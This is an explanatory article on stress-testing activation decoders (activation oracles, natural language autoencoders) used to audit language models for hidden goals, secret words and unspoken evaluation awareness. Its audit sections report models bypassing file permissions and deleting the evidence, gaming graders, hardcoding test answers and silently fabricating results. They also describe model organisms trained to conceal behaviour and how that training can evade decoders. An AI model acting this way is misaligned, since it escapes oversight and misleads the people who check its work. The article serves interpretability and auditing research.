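# How to stress-test natural-language activation decoders

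## How activation decoders work and what they are used for

An activation decoder is a language model that takes the internal activations of another language model, the target model, as input and produces statements about them in ordinary language. Researchers have developed several kinds since 2024. LatentQA decoders and activation oracles answer questions about activations, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe them without being given a question.

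These tools are most useful to auditors, who examine a model for dangerous tendencies, usually before its developer releases it. A model can act on a goal, secret or motive that never appears in its answers or written reasoning. That intent may still show up in the activations, and a decoder might put it into words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already uses decoders this way. It is harder to know how far to trust the output, because a decoder will produce a fluent English sentence about any activation, including one that carries no trace of what the sentence describes.

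### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the list at every token position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 36 layers gives 36,000 activations, each usually thousands of numbers long.

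The information in an activation depends on where in the model it is read. In the early layers it mostly reflects the current input token, and in the final layers it mostly reflects the word the model is about to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that one technique for listing the words an activation promotes works best between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone using a decoder therefore has to choose a read site, meaning the layers and token positions that supply its input.

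The older tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that detects one property. Training a probe requires labelled examples of that property, so the auditor must already know what to look for. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, was meant to avoid this limitation without any training. It inserts an activation into an ordinary copy of the model, at the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the copy's next word is a clue to what the activation contains. However, Barez and colleagues explain that the copy was not trained on activations inserted this way, so its output can degrade or distort the contents.

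### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's *LatentQA* (2024) dealt with that problem by training the copy. The name refers to the task of answering natural-language questions about activations, and also to the dataset and method that introduced the task.

Training starts with a prompt that fixes some property of the target model's behavior. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt is an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The target model processes the prompt, and the researchers store its activations. An off-the-shelf commercial model writes a question about the property and the correct answer. In this example, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory. The researchers then insert the stored activations into a second copy of the target model, overwriting that copy's own, and append the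 question. They fine-tune the copy to make the correct answer more probable, minimizing $-\log p(a \mid h, q)$ averaged over the training set, where $h$ is the activations, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the answer.

Training a LatentQA decoder requires a correct answer for every example, and the researchers have these answers only because they put the property into the prompt themselves. A hidden intent that a model picked up in training does not appear in any prompt, so using a LatentQA decoder to look for one relies on the decoder's skill carrying over from stated instructions to unstated motives.

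### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the design and widened the training, on the theory that a decoder with more varied practice would cope better with unfamiliar questions. An oracle's input consists of the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each stored activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

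$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, or even the difference between two models' activations, without separate calibration. The oracle uses addition instead of LatentQA's overwriting because overwriting made the activations grow excessively during training.

The training set has about a million examples, totaling about 65 million tokens. Some come from LatentQA's question-answer data, and others recast seven existing classification datasets as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The rest are context prediction tasks. The oracle receives activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and must produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or after it. These tasks need no labels, so more can be made from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took 10 hours on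 one H100 graphics processor, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

An oracle is trained only on activations from the ordinary version of its target model. Karvonen and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to versions that they or others had fine-tuned to hide something. This resembles a real audit, where nobody has labelled activations from a model with the intent the auditor is looking for. But every success therefore depends on generalization, which may work for one kind of secret and fail for another.

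### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train a question-answering decoder only on data where they know what the activations hold, which covers a narrow range of what activations might hold. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by turning an activation into text and then reconstructing the activation from that text.

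Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes the arrangement as three copies of one model. The target copy stays frozen and supplies activations. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with one slot in it, and the activation fills the slot. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the read site. It sees the description and nothing else, and it outputs a guess at the original activation. Training drives down the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the guess:

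$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $AV$ samples for $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the mean activation:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

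A reconstructor that always guesses the mean gets an FVE of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns to predict the true activation by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It samples descriptions of an activation, each description receives a reward equal to its negative reconstruction error, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the text readable.

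The loss does not require a description to be true, or even legible. In early runs that started from plain copies of the model, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. Legibility comes largely from a warm start, in which both copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and they concede that this introduces unknown biases. An NLA's output reads like an account of a model's thoughts partly because its first training examples had that form, so the style is no evidence that the account is right.

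A decoder can also achieve a high FVE while missing a single secret, because the secret may explain very little of the variance. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that scores on some of their tests fell after the first 100 training iterations while reconstruction kept improving.

### Following a secret word through a decoder

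Suppose that someone has fine-tuned a model to play a guessing game. Its secret word is "moon", and it gives hints but never states the word. (Testers use families of such models because the right answer is known in advance.) An auditor points a decoder at the model's activations. For the test to record a legitimate success, five things have to hold:

1. The intent exists: the model really has "moon" as its word and acts on it.
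2. The activations at the read site represent it.
3. The decoder can read it there.
4. The decoder's output states it.
5. The judge, a person or another language model, recognizes it in the output.

Fine-tuning does not always work. The model may learn a general habit of talking in riddles without learning a particular word, which leaves no word for a decoder to find. Playing the game many times can show whether the hints describe the moon.

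Whether a decoder reveals a secret can depend on the read site, meaning the layer and position it reads. Bazzani and Mossing tried a standard NLA on models of this kind. For six secret words, including "moon", it produced the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it had trained on. It also produced the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere later. A tester who read layer 24 halfway through a reply could therefore record a failure even though the word was readable a few layers earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met the same problem with a subtler secret. Their subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known errors of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. NLAs that read it just before the midpoint of its layers mentioned this motive. NLAs that read it two-thirds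 of the way up often mentioned the individual quirks that followed from the motive, but never the motive itself. A probe can help because finding "moon" at the read site shows that the word is there, although finding nothing doesn't show that it is absent.

Even when the word is present, the decoder may not be trained well enough to read it. On the secret-word models, recovery kept rising through most of NLA training, so later versions were finding words that earlier versions had missed. Bazzani and Mossing test reading ability on its own by adding a vector for a known concept to the target model's activations and checking whether the NLA mentions that concept. If the NLA misses it, the reason can't be that the concept was absent from the target model. Some contents may be unreadable for any decoder, however well trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with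 an implanted trigger phrase cannot put the trigger into words, even where other methods detect it.

A decoder can read a word from an activation without writing it down. An NLA has limited space, and its training favors whatever helps reconstruction, so "moon" competes for space with details about the sentence's grammar and the chat's format. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that something similar explains the scores that fell late in training. An oracle can be asked directly, "What is the secret word?", but the wording matters. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rephrasings moved oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The same group fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, which may help distinguish a failure to read a word from a failure to write it down. If a fine-tuned verbalizer answers "moon" for this model and other words for other models, but its free descriptions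 never mention the word, it probably read the word and left it out. The comparison is imperfect because the extra fine-tuning may also improve the verbalizer's ability to read activations.

Recovery, the share of hidden intents that the output correctly names, always depends on a stated scoring rule, so it can change a good deal while the decoder stays the same. For example, if the output describes a pale disc that lights up the night, a search for the string "moon" scores it as a miss. The judge that Bazzani and Mossing used, Claude Opus 4.8, could make three guesses from each description and would quite likely name the moon.

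Leaving lucky guesses aside, recovery is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$\text{recovery}=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

If each is 0.8, recovery is only 0.33. A tester can't tell from that number alone whether the decoder is poor or the judge is too strict, and these problems need different fixes. A failed test must therefore show which condition failed. Bazzani and Mossing partly address this by listing reasons why useful information might not appear: the activations lack it, training does not reward reporting it, or the NLA has not yet learned to report it. Their list covers the middle of the chain, which leaves the tester to check whether the intent exists and whether the judge can spot it.

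A real audit is meant to find out whether the intent exists, so nobody knows beforehand. If a decoder's output doesn't mention an intent, the auditor needs evidence about the other four conditions to conclude anything from that, and this evidence has to come from models whose secrets are known.

### Three claims a test might support

"The decoder works" can mean at least three things: that it suggests hypotheses to an auditor, that it works as an alarm, or that its failure to report hidden intent is evidence that none exists. Results that clearly establish the first may provide almost no evidence for the third.

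A decoder used to generate hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as the auditor checks each lead by other means before acting on it. Showing that it is useful requires only some correct leads that the auditor would probably not have thought of otherwise, without too much effort wasted on the wrong ones.

A decoder used as an alarm runs over many transcripts, and its flags have consequences, so its false-positive and false-negative rates both matter. They have to be measured at a fixed threshold, on traffic similar to what the decoder will be used on. Suppose 100 transcripts in 100,000 involve a hidden intent, and the decoder flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It then raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones, so even with a 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer would face twelve or thirteen false alarms for every true one. A collection of striking examples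 cannot reveal this problem, because it doesn't show how often the decoder flags innocent transcripts.

Silence is the most demanding of the three. Let $\pi$ be the auditor's initial probability that a hidden intent exists and $r$ the decoder's recovery, and assume generously that the decoder never accuses an innocent model. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

$$P(\text{intent}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

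Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA, but no access to the training data, found the hidden motive of the Haiku 3.5 model in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without NLAs. This is good evidence that NLAs suggest useful hypotheses. But with $r = 0.15$ in the formula and a starting probability of 10%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 8.6%. Lowering it to 1% would require a recovery of about 91%. That rate would have to hold for whatever intent the audited model might have, including one that is unusually hard to decode, and a recovery of 91% on secret words would not establish this.

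A decoder can miss even what the target model has written in its response. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the test is whether it resorts to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its response that the scenario looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's responses did. They had decoded only fifty randomly chosen tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. Sampling could explain many of the misses. If 30 tokens out of 3,000 carry the suspicion, fifty random picks miss all of them about 60% of the time. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

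Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the activations do not encode a property. At least as much caution is needed when a decoder does not mention a property, because a decoder can fail in all the ways a probe can and can also leave out information it has extracted from the activations.

### Use in pre-deployment audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the most modest of the three claims. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, which the auditor then checks with other, possibly more resource-intensive methods. They advise reading for themes that recur across tokens and giving little weight to single specific statements, because NLAs confabulate, producing fluent, specific statements that are false.

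Anthropic used verbalizers in audits before it published how they work, at first under another name. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) lists "activation oracles" among the company's practical tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company later renamed the technique "activation verbalizer" to distinguish it from the supervised oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. Without that explanation, a reader comparing audits could mistake the two names for different techniques.

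The Opus 4.6 audit contains the best example of NLA descriptions suggesting a hypothesis that was later confirmed. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, in one case before the prompt contained any plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, then searched the training data and found such examples.

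In another case from that audit, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence an output, confirmed the advance calculation but did not establish what the references to deception meant. The researchers interpreted these references as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on the NLA and the researchers' judgment.

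Auditors of Mythos Preview applied the verbalizer to some of the worst behavior they had seen. An early version of the model got around a limit on its file permissions and made its workaround delete itself, with a comment giving a harmless reason. At the cleanup step, the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that researchers have labelled with concepts, were consistent with this output.

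On another task, the verbalizer's output indicated that the same model was reasoning about a grader while deleting a test file, though the model's text never mentioned grading. The sparse autoencoder did not corroborate this. Anthropic was still inclined to believe the verbalizer, because the theme appeared on about 10% of tokens, and to suspect that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but nearby activations come from much the same context and go through the same decoder, so a mistaken reading could recur as easily as a correct one. Anthropic also notes that it did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

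The Mythos Preview audit also estimated how often the model suspected it was being tested. The verbalizer read one token at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated test scenarios, and a grader looked for signs of suspicion. Together with a check of the model's own text, this found awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and ambiguous signs in a further 9.4%. Only seven of roughly 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed unspoken awareness. The contrast suggests that the verbalizer was responding to something real. However, a probe for the same property agreed with it only weakly, and both methods flagged the four examples that the system card presents. Those examples are fair evidence that the phenomenon exists, but much weaker evidence for the 7.6% figure.

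Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a use closer to monitoring. The company sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's training and decoded fifty random tokens in each. A classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions reflected such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier found signs that the model was trying to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes.

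Rates like these are sensitive to small errors. The system card does not specify how many positive readings are needed to flag an episode. If one is enough, as it was in the evaluation-awareness measurements by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a false reading once in every thousand tokens would by itself flag nearly 5% of episodes, assuming the errors are independent. Anthropic thinks the true rate could well be higher than 5%, because the pipeline reads so few tokens, and says early experiments give it some confidence that the NLA is not simply hallucinating. But it calls the findings preliminary and says it does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

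## Models with a known hidden intent

To score a decoder, a tester needs a true answer to compare its output with, but nobody can observe what a model intends. The transcript shows only what the model wrote. Asking the model helps little, because a model with a hidden intent may deny it. Labelling activations by hand would require the ability the decoder is supposed to supply. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that anyone whose experiment labels a statement about an activation as true or false has either solved this problem or assumed that it doesn't arise.

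Testers usually create the intent themselves. They train a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known trait such as a hidden goal, and check whether the decoder's output reveals that trait. How useful the score is depends on how sure the testers can be that the trait is there, and on how closely it resembles one a model might pick up in ordinary training.

### Three kinds of truth

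Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input text, the activation, and the model's processing, which includes whatever the model plans or intends. For the model whose secret word is "moon", "The user has asked for a hint" is about the input, "This activation represents the word moon" is about the activation, and "The model is choosing its words to describe the moon" is about the processing. Only the statement about the input can be checked directly, by reading the transcript.

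The distinction has a precise form. Let $\pi$ be a forward pass, meaning the weights, the input and the computation that together produce an activation $h$, and let $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ be the set of all statements that are true of it. An activation settles a statement if the statement is true of every forward pass that could have produced that activation:

$$A_h(h)=\bigcap\{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}$$

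Auditors mostly care about statements that the activation settles but the transcript does not. If a model hiding the word "moon" and a model chatting about tides could both produce the same activation, that activation doesn't settle whether there is a secret. A decoder that reports a secret from it is guessing, even if the guess is right.

In Denamganaï's own experiments, a description counts as false if it mentions something absent from the conversation, and claims about the model's processing go untested. With a model organism, a tester can check such claims against two kinds of evidence: the training was meant to produce a certain intent, and the model behaves as if it had that intent. But this evidence applies to the model as a whole and doesn't show which activations in a long reply carry the intent. If the decoder doesn't mention the moon at a particular token, the tester can't tell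 from the label whether the decoder missed the word or the activation didn't contain it.

### Secret words, a hidden motive and a signal for each prompt

The simplest organisms are secret-word models like the one in the "moon" example, usually called Taboo models after the board game. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced them. They are trained on hints that omit the word and on denials of wrong guesses, so they don't confirm the word even when a user guesses it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two other families. Models in one family give advice that suits a user of a particular gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Models in the other follow an encoded instruction in their prompt but won't reveal it.

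The word "moon" appears nowhere in a Taboo model's training data or prompt. The model has to infer it from hints in 300 conversations, so a tester can't assume it did. Cywiński and colleagues checked by giving each model a task that is hard to do without the secret. They asked the Taboo models to pick any word and give hints about it, since a model that had learned its secret word should keep picking that one. They gave the gender models two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as an untrained model that had the secret in its prompt, while untrained models without the secret performed at or near chance. Every model organism needs a check like this before a tester blames the decoder for failing to find the secret.

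These models are easy to make and score, but their secrets are unlike the ones auditors worry about. Readers can often guess a Taboo model's word from its hints. The gender secret has only two possible values, so random guessing is right half the time.

The model that exploits the errors of reward models comes closer to having a real hidden motive. Marks and colleagues (2025) developed the design, which includes training the model to conceal its motive. The motive explains the model's many odd habits, so a tester can distinguish a decoder that names a habit from one that names the motive. In a blind exercise, three of four human teams found the motive. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a replication with its training data, so outside testers can use the design. However, because the design covers only one motive, a good result could mean that a decoder identifies motives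 well or just that this one is easy to identify.

These secrets stay the same across conversations, but whether a model thinks it is being tested can change with every prompt, so a tester needs a label for each one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning.

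Telling the model whether it is being evaluated can change how often the sign appears. When the system prompt said the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of responses on every dataset tested. When the prompt said it was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5% to 94%. Without such statements, the sign appeared mostly on exam-style questions. It appeared on nearly all items from the multiple-choice test MMLU but on few of the safety tests, even those where the original model often remarked that someone might be testing it. On tasks where the model uses tools as an agent, the sign rarely appeared even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The label therefore covers only part of what people mean by evaluation awareness.

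Donnelly and colleagues then used activation oracles to predict the sign from activations that came before it. At the best read site, an oracle scored a prompt that led to the sign higher than one that didn't about 63% of the time (chance is 50%). The oracle may be poor at reading recognition, the sign may be an imperfect marker of recognition, or the model may not yet have reached a decision at that point. Results from one organism are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

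### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular contexts. The latter include withholding information from users who might harm animals and subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and hardcoding answers so that code passes the tests for an impossible problem.

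Only some of these behaviors are hidden intents in the full sense, because we often know what a model was trained to do but not why it does it. The model that tries to make users emotionally attached has something like a motive, while the model that invents citations may only have a habit. A test of whether a decoder can find motives should score the two kinds of behavior separately.

Each behavior comes in four versions, because the researchers used two ways of instilling it and two kinds of training against confession. They trained half of the models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators observe the behavior in a fictional model called PRISM-4. In the tests, every model gets a system prompt that identifies it as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behavior.

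The two methods could give a decoder different things to find. Document training exposes a model to thousands of English descriptions of its secret, while transcript training provides only examples. A decoder may therefore recover a description from a document-trained model without detecting any disposition to act on the secret. Document training can also leave accidental clues. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Believe It or Not* that asking about "surprising beliefs" can expose an implanted fact, and they advise against training documents that describe the fact as surprising.

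Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behavior by testing every model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit it. A classifier scored each response, and they calculated the share that scored at least 5 out of 10. Every trained Llama model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model, even after training against confession.

That standard is fairly low, since a model can beat the original without showing the behavior often. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preregistered criteria to select seven of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, that showed their behavior clearly compared with the original, and ran their experiments on those. A tester who skips this step could blame a decoder for missing a behavior that the model barely showed.

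#### Training against confession

Before the final stage of training, many of the models admitted their behavior when asked. An auditor could catch such a model without a decoder, and would learn little from doing so about models that conceal things competently. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained all 56 models not to confess. Half received supervised fine-tuning and half received KTO, a form of preference training. KTO was more effective.

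The confession rate is the share of responses in which a model described its hidden behavior. Measured on 50 prompts held out from training, it dropped substantially after supervised fine-tuning and further after KTO. Document-trained models still had a higher rate than transcript-trained ones.

Confession had also been useful evidence that a model knew about its own behavior. Before this stage, all the document-trained models confessed frequently, but most of the transcript-trained models did not confess reliably. The behavior of these transcript-trained models is well established, but there is less reason to think that they represent it as a fact about themselves. An oracle asked "What is this model hiding?" might find no answer in such a model, even if an oracle asked about the conversation could detect the behavior as it happened.

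#### Investigator results

Sheshadri and colleagues then gave each model to an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't use activations. They used a helper model to write many varied inputs, then returned the target model's responses. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it had to start its replies with chosen words.

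The activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts at one layer. It was one of the two strongest white-box tools (tools that use a model's internals), and it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. That is weak evidence of a general benefit, because a useless tool would beat chat alone on about seven by chance. The oracle did very well on some models. One was trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation and had supervised training against confessing. On that model, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and the oracle succeeded in 14. Two of the best tools that didn't use activations each succeeded in 15.

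The benefit of white-box tools depended heavily on how the model had been trained. These are the averages over all five of them, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering:

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Investigator success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Almost the same as with chat alone |
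| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower than with chat alone |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower than with chat alone |

The tools differed in ways the averages don't show. Steering toward honesty badly hurt the investigator's performance because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. But on the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points, so the oracle can't have helped much there.

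An investigator's score can differ from how much the decoder recovered. The investigator can find a behavior by chatting with the model and never use the decoder, or it can overlook a good clue. In one case, the model's secret was that it hardcodes test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a close clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They also measured the tools without an investigator, by having one classifier guess the behavior from a tool's output and another judge whether single outputs contained strong evidence of it. Testing the decoder itself requires such measurements alongside the investigator's score.

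### Hiding from questions and hiding from a decoder

Training a model not to reveal a hidden intent changes how it answers questions. This training does not directly reward keeping information out of the activations, so the intent can stay readable there after the model's answers stop revealing it.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, show the difference with 20 secret-word versions of Qwen3-8B. Half were cooperative models that gave hints, and half were strict models that had learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. An oracle trained only on the ordinary model read both kinds. When cooperative models gave hints without saying the word, the oracle named it exactly 93% of the time. (The same researchers also trained oracles on the secret-word models themselves, which often made them worse at naming the word they had trained on.)

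Strict models were harder to read. The oracle often failed to produce the exact word, though it still gave the right word more weight than expected by chance. The difficulty probably arises because a model needs its secret word to write a good hint but not to refuse. Training that targets only a model's answers can therefore make the model harder to decode by changing what it is doing when the decoder reads it.

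This may also have happened in AuditBench. The oracle's prompts were generic, and a model that has learned to deflect such prompts may not use its hidden behavior while answering them. A poor result on the KTO models could therefore be due to the read site. A good result would show that the decoder can read a model that doesn't answer questions honestly, but not that it can read one rewarded during training for being unreadable.

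### What to hold out

Turning a decoder into an auditing tool involves many choices, including the layer, the question, the number of samples and how to filter the output. If the developers make these choices by looking at the test models, the score will be higher than it would be on new models, so they need separate models for development.

AuditBench has 12 development models, which cover six of the 14 behaviors, each instilled by both methods. All 12 had supervised training against confession. The researchers used them to tune their tools, including several filtering stages for the sparse autoencoder and the oracle. Of the remaining models, 32 have behaviors that were not used in development, and 12 have one of the six development behaviors but were trained with KTO instead.

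This split is sensible, but the overall results don't follow it. They must include the development models, because deferring to users is a development behavior and its results cover 64 runs per tool, 16 on each of its four versions. The oracle's 14 successes in 16 runs also came from a development model. White-box tools did best on models with supervised training against confession, a group that includes all 12 development models. KTO may well make models harder to read, but tuning could explain some of the difference. Separate scores for the development models and the 32 models with new behaviors would show how much.

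The intents are the first thing to hold out, and the data has to be split by model or by intent. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified the secret word almost perfectly, but activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and test data. As they point out, such a probe might be identifying the model rather than the word. Even a new secret word differs little from the old ones, so if the aim is to find hidden motives, the held-out set should include motives of a different kind from those used in development.

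Base models and methods of instilling an intent need the same treatment. The AuditBench results show that a tool tuned on document-trained models could look excellent and then fail on transcript-trained ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The training methods that produced the most readable quirks sometimes differed between the two models.

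Evaluators can easily overlook the effect of question wording. The AuditBench oracle answered one default question five times at each token, which shows how much its answers vary by chance but not how much they depend on the wording. Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 combinations of question format and layer, and reported the one with the best median across the same four benchmarks they used for the final score. Selecting the oracle's best combination this way inflates its score. They partly corrected for this by selecting the best of the same 18 combinations for the underlying model without oracle training. That model reached 0.58 and the oracle 0.63, so the training had added very little. Choosing the question on development models and then keeping it fixed would avoid the problem.

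### Tests that need no planted goal

A tester can also look for things that an ordinary model does or knows without saying so. Bazzani and Mossing designed three such tests for Qwen3-8B.

The first test is about latent knowledge, meaning information that a model picks up from a text but can't or won't report. For example, having some idea of a blogger's age helps a model predict the next word of a post, but nobody trains a chat assistant to guess ages. The test uses blog posts by authors in three age groups, book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. The datasets include the true answers. To check that the knowledge was latent, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it saw NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it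 saw the text itself.

The test of hint influence concerns the model's processing, specifically whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The model sees 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model gets the last question wrong, the tester removes the misleading hint and runs the model again. A different answer means that the hint influenced the model. A judge then reads the NLA's description of the activation at the final square and decides whether the model was influenced.

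The rerun establishes cause and effect without relying on the model's own account, but it doesn't show that the activation contains this information. A hint can sway a model without the model representing that it has been swayed, so even a perfect decoder might do badly. Neither changes to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 iterations improved the scores on this test.

The third test, for silent fabrication, gives the model a clerical task, such as looking up a license, but the tool it needs is broken. Sometimes the model makes up a result without disclosing it. The tester keeps those cases, and a judge checks whether the NLA's descriptions suggest that the model represents the result as false. One description mentioned "mock license records".

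The true answer is less complete here because the broken tool shows that the result is made up, but not that the model represents it as made up. If the NLA doesn't mention fabrication, the reason might be that the model lost track of what it had really looked up. Results also varied so much between training runs of the same NLA design that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare designs.

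These tests depend on the limitations of the target model. Claude Opus 4.8 can work out a writer's native language or a book's period from the text far better than Qwen3-8B can, so an NLA has much less latent knowledge to reveal. A tester would have to find attributes that Opus can't report. The hint test works for any model that sometimes follows misleading hints, and the fabrication test works for any model that sometimes fabricates. None of the three tests involves a goal the model is trying to protect, so they can supplement model organisms but not replace them.

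### Are planted intents easier to read?

The most serious objection to model organisms is that planted intents may be much easier to read than acquired ones. Training on thousands of examples of one behavior could leave a more obvious mark on a model's activations than the long and varied training of a commercial model would.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the planted behavior. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the average difference between the two models' activations:

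$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right)$$

These averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words like "culinary". An automated investigator given this information and five queries identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

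Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do better on those examples by representing cakes all the time. In support of this, removing the difference direction made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and made two of three models better on ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

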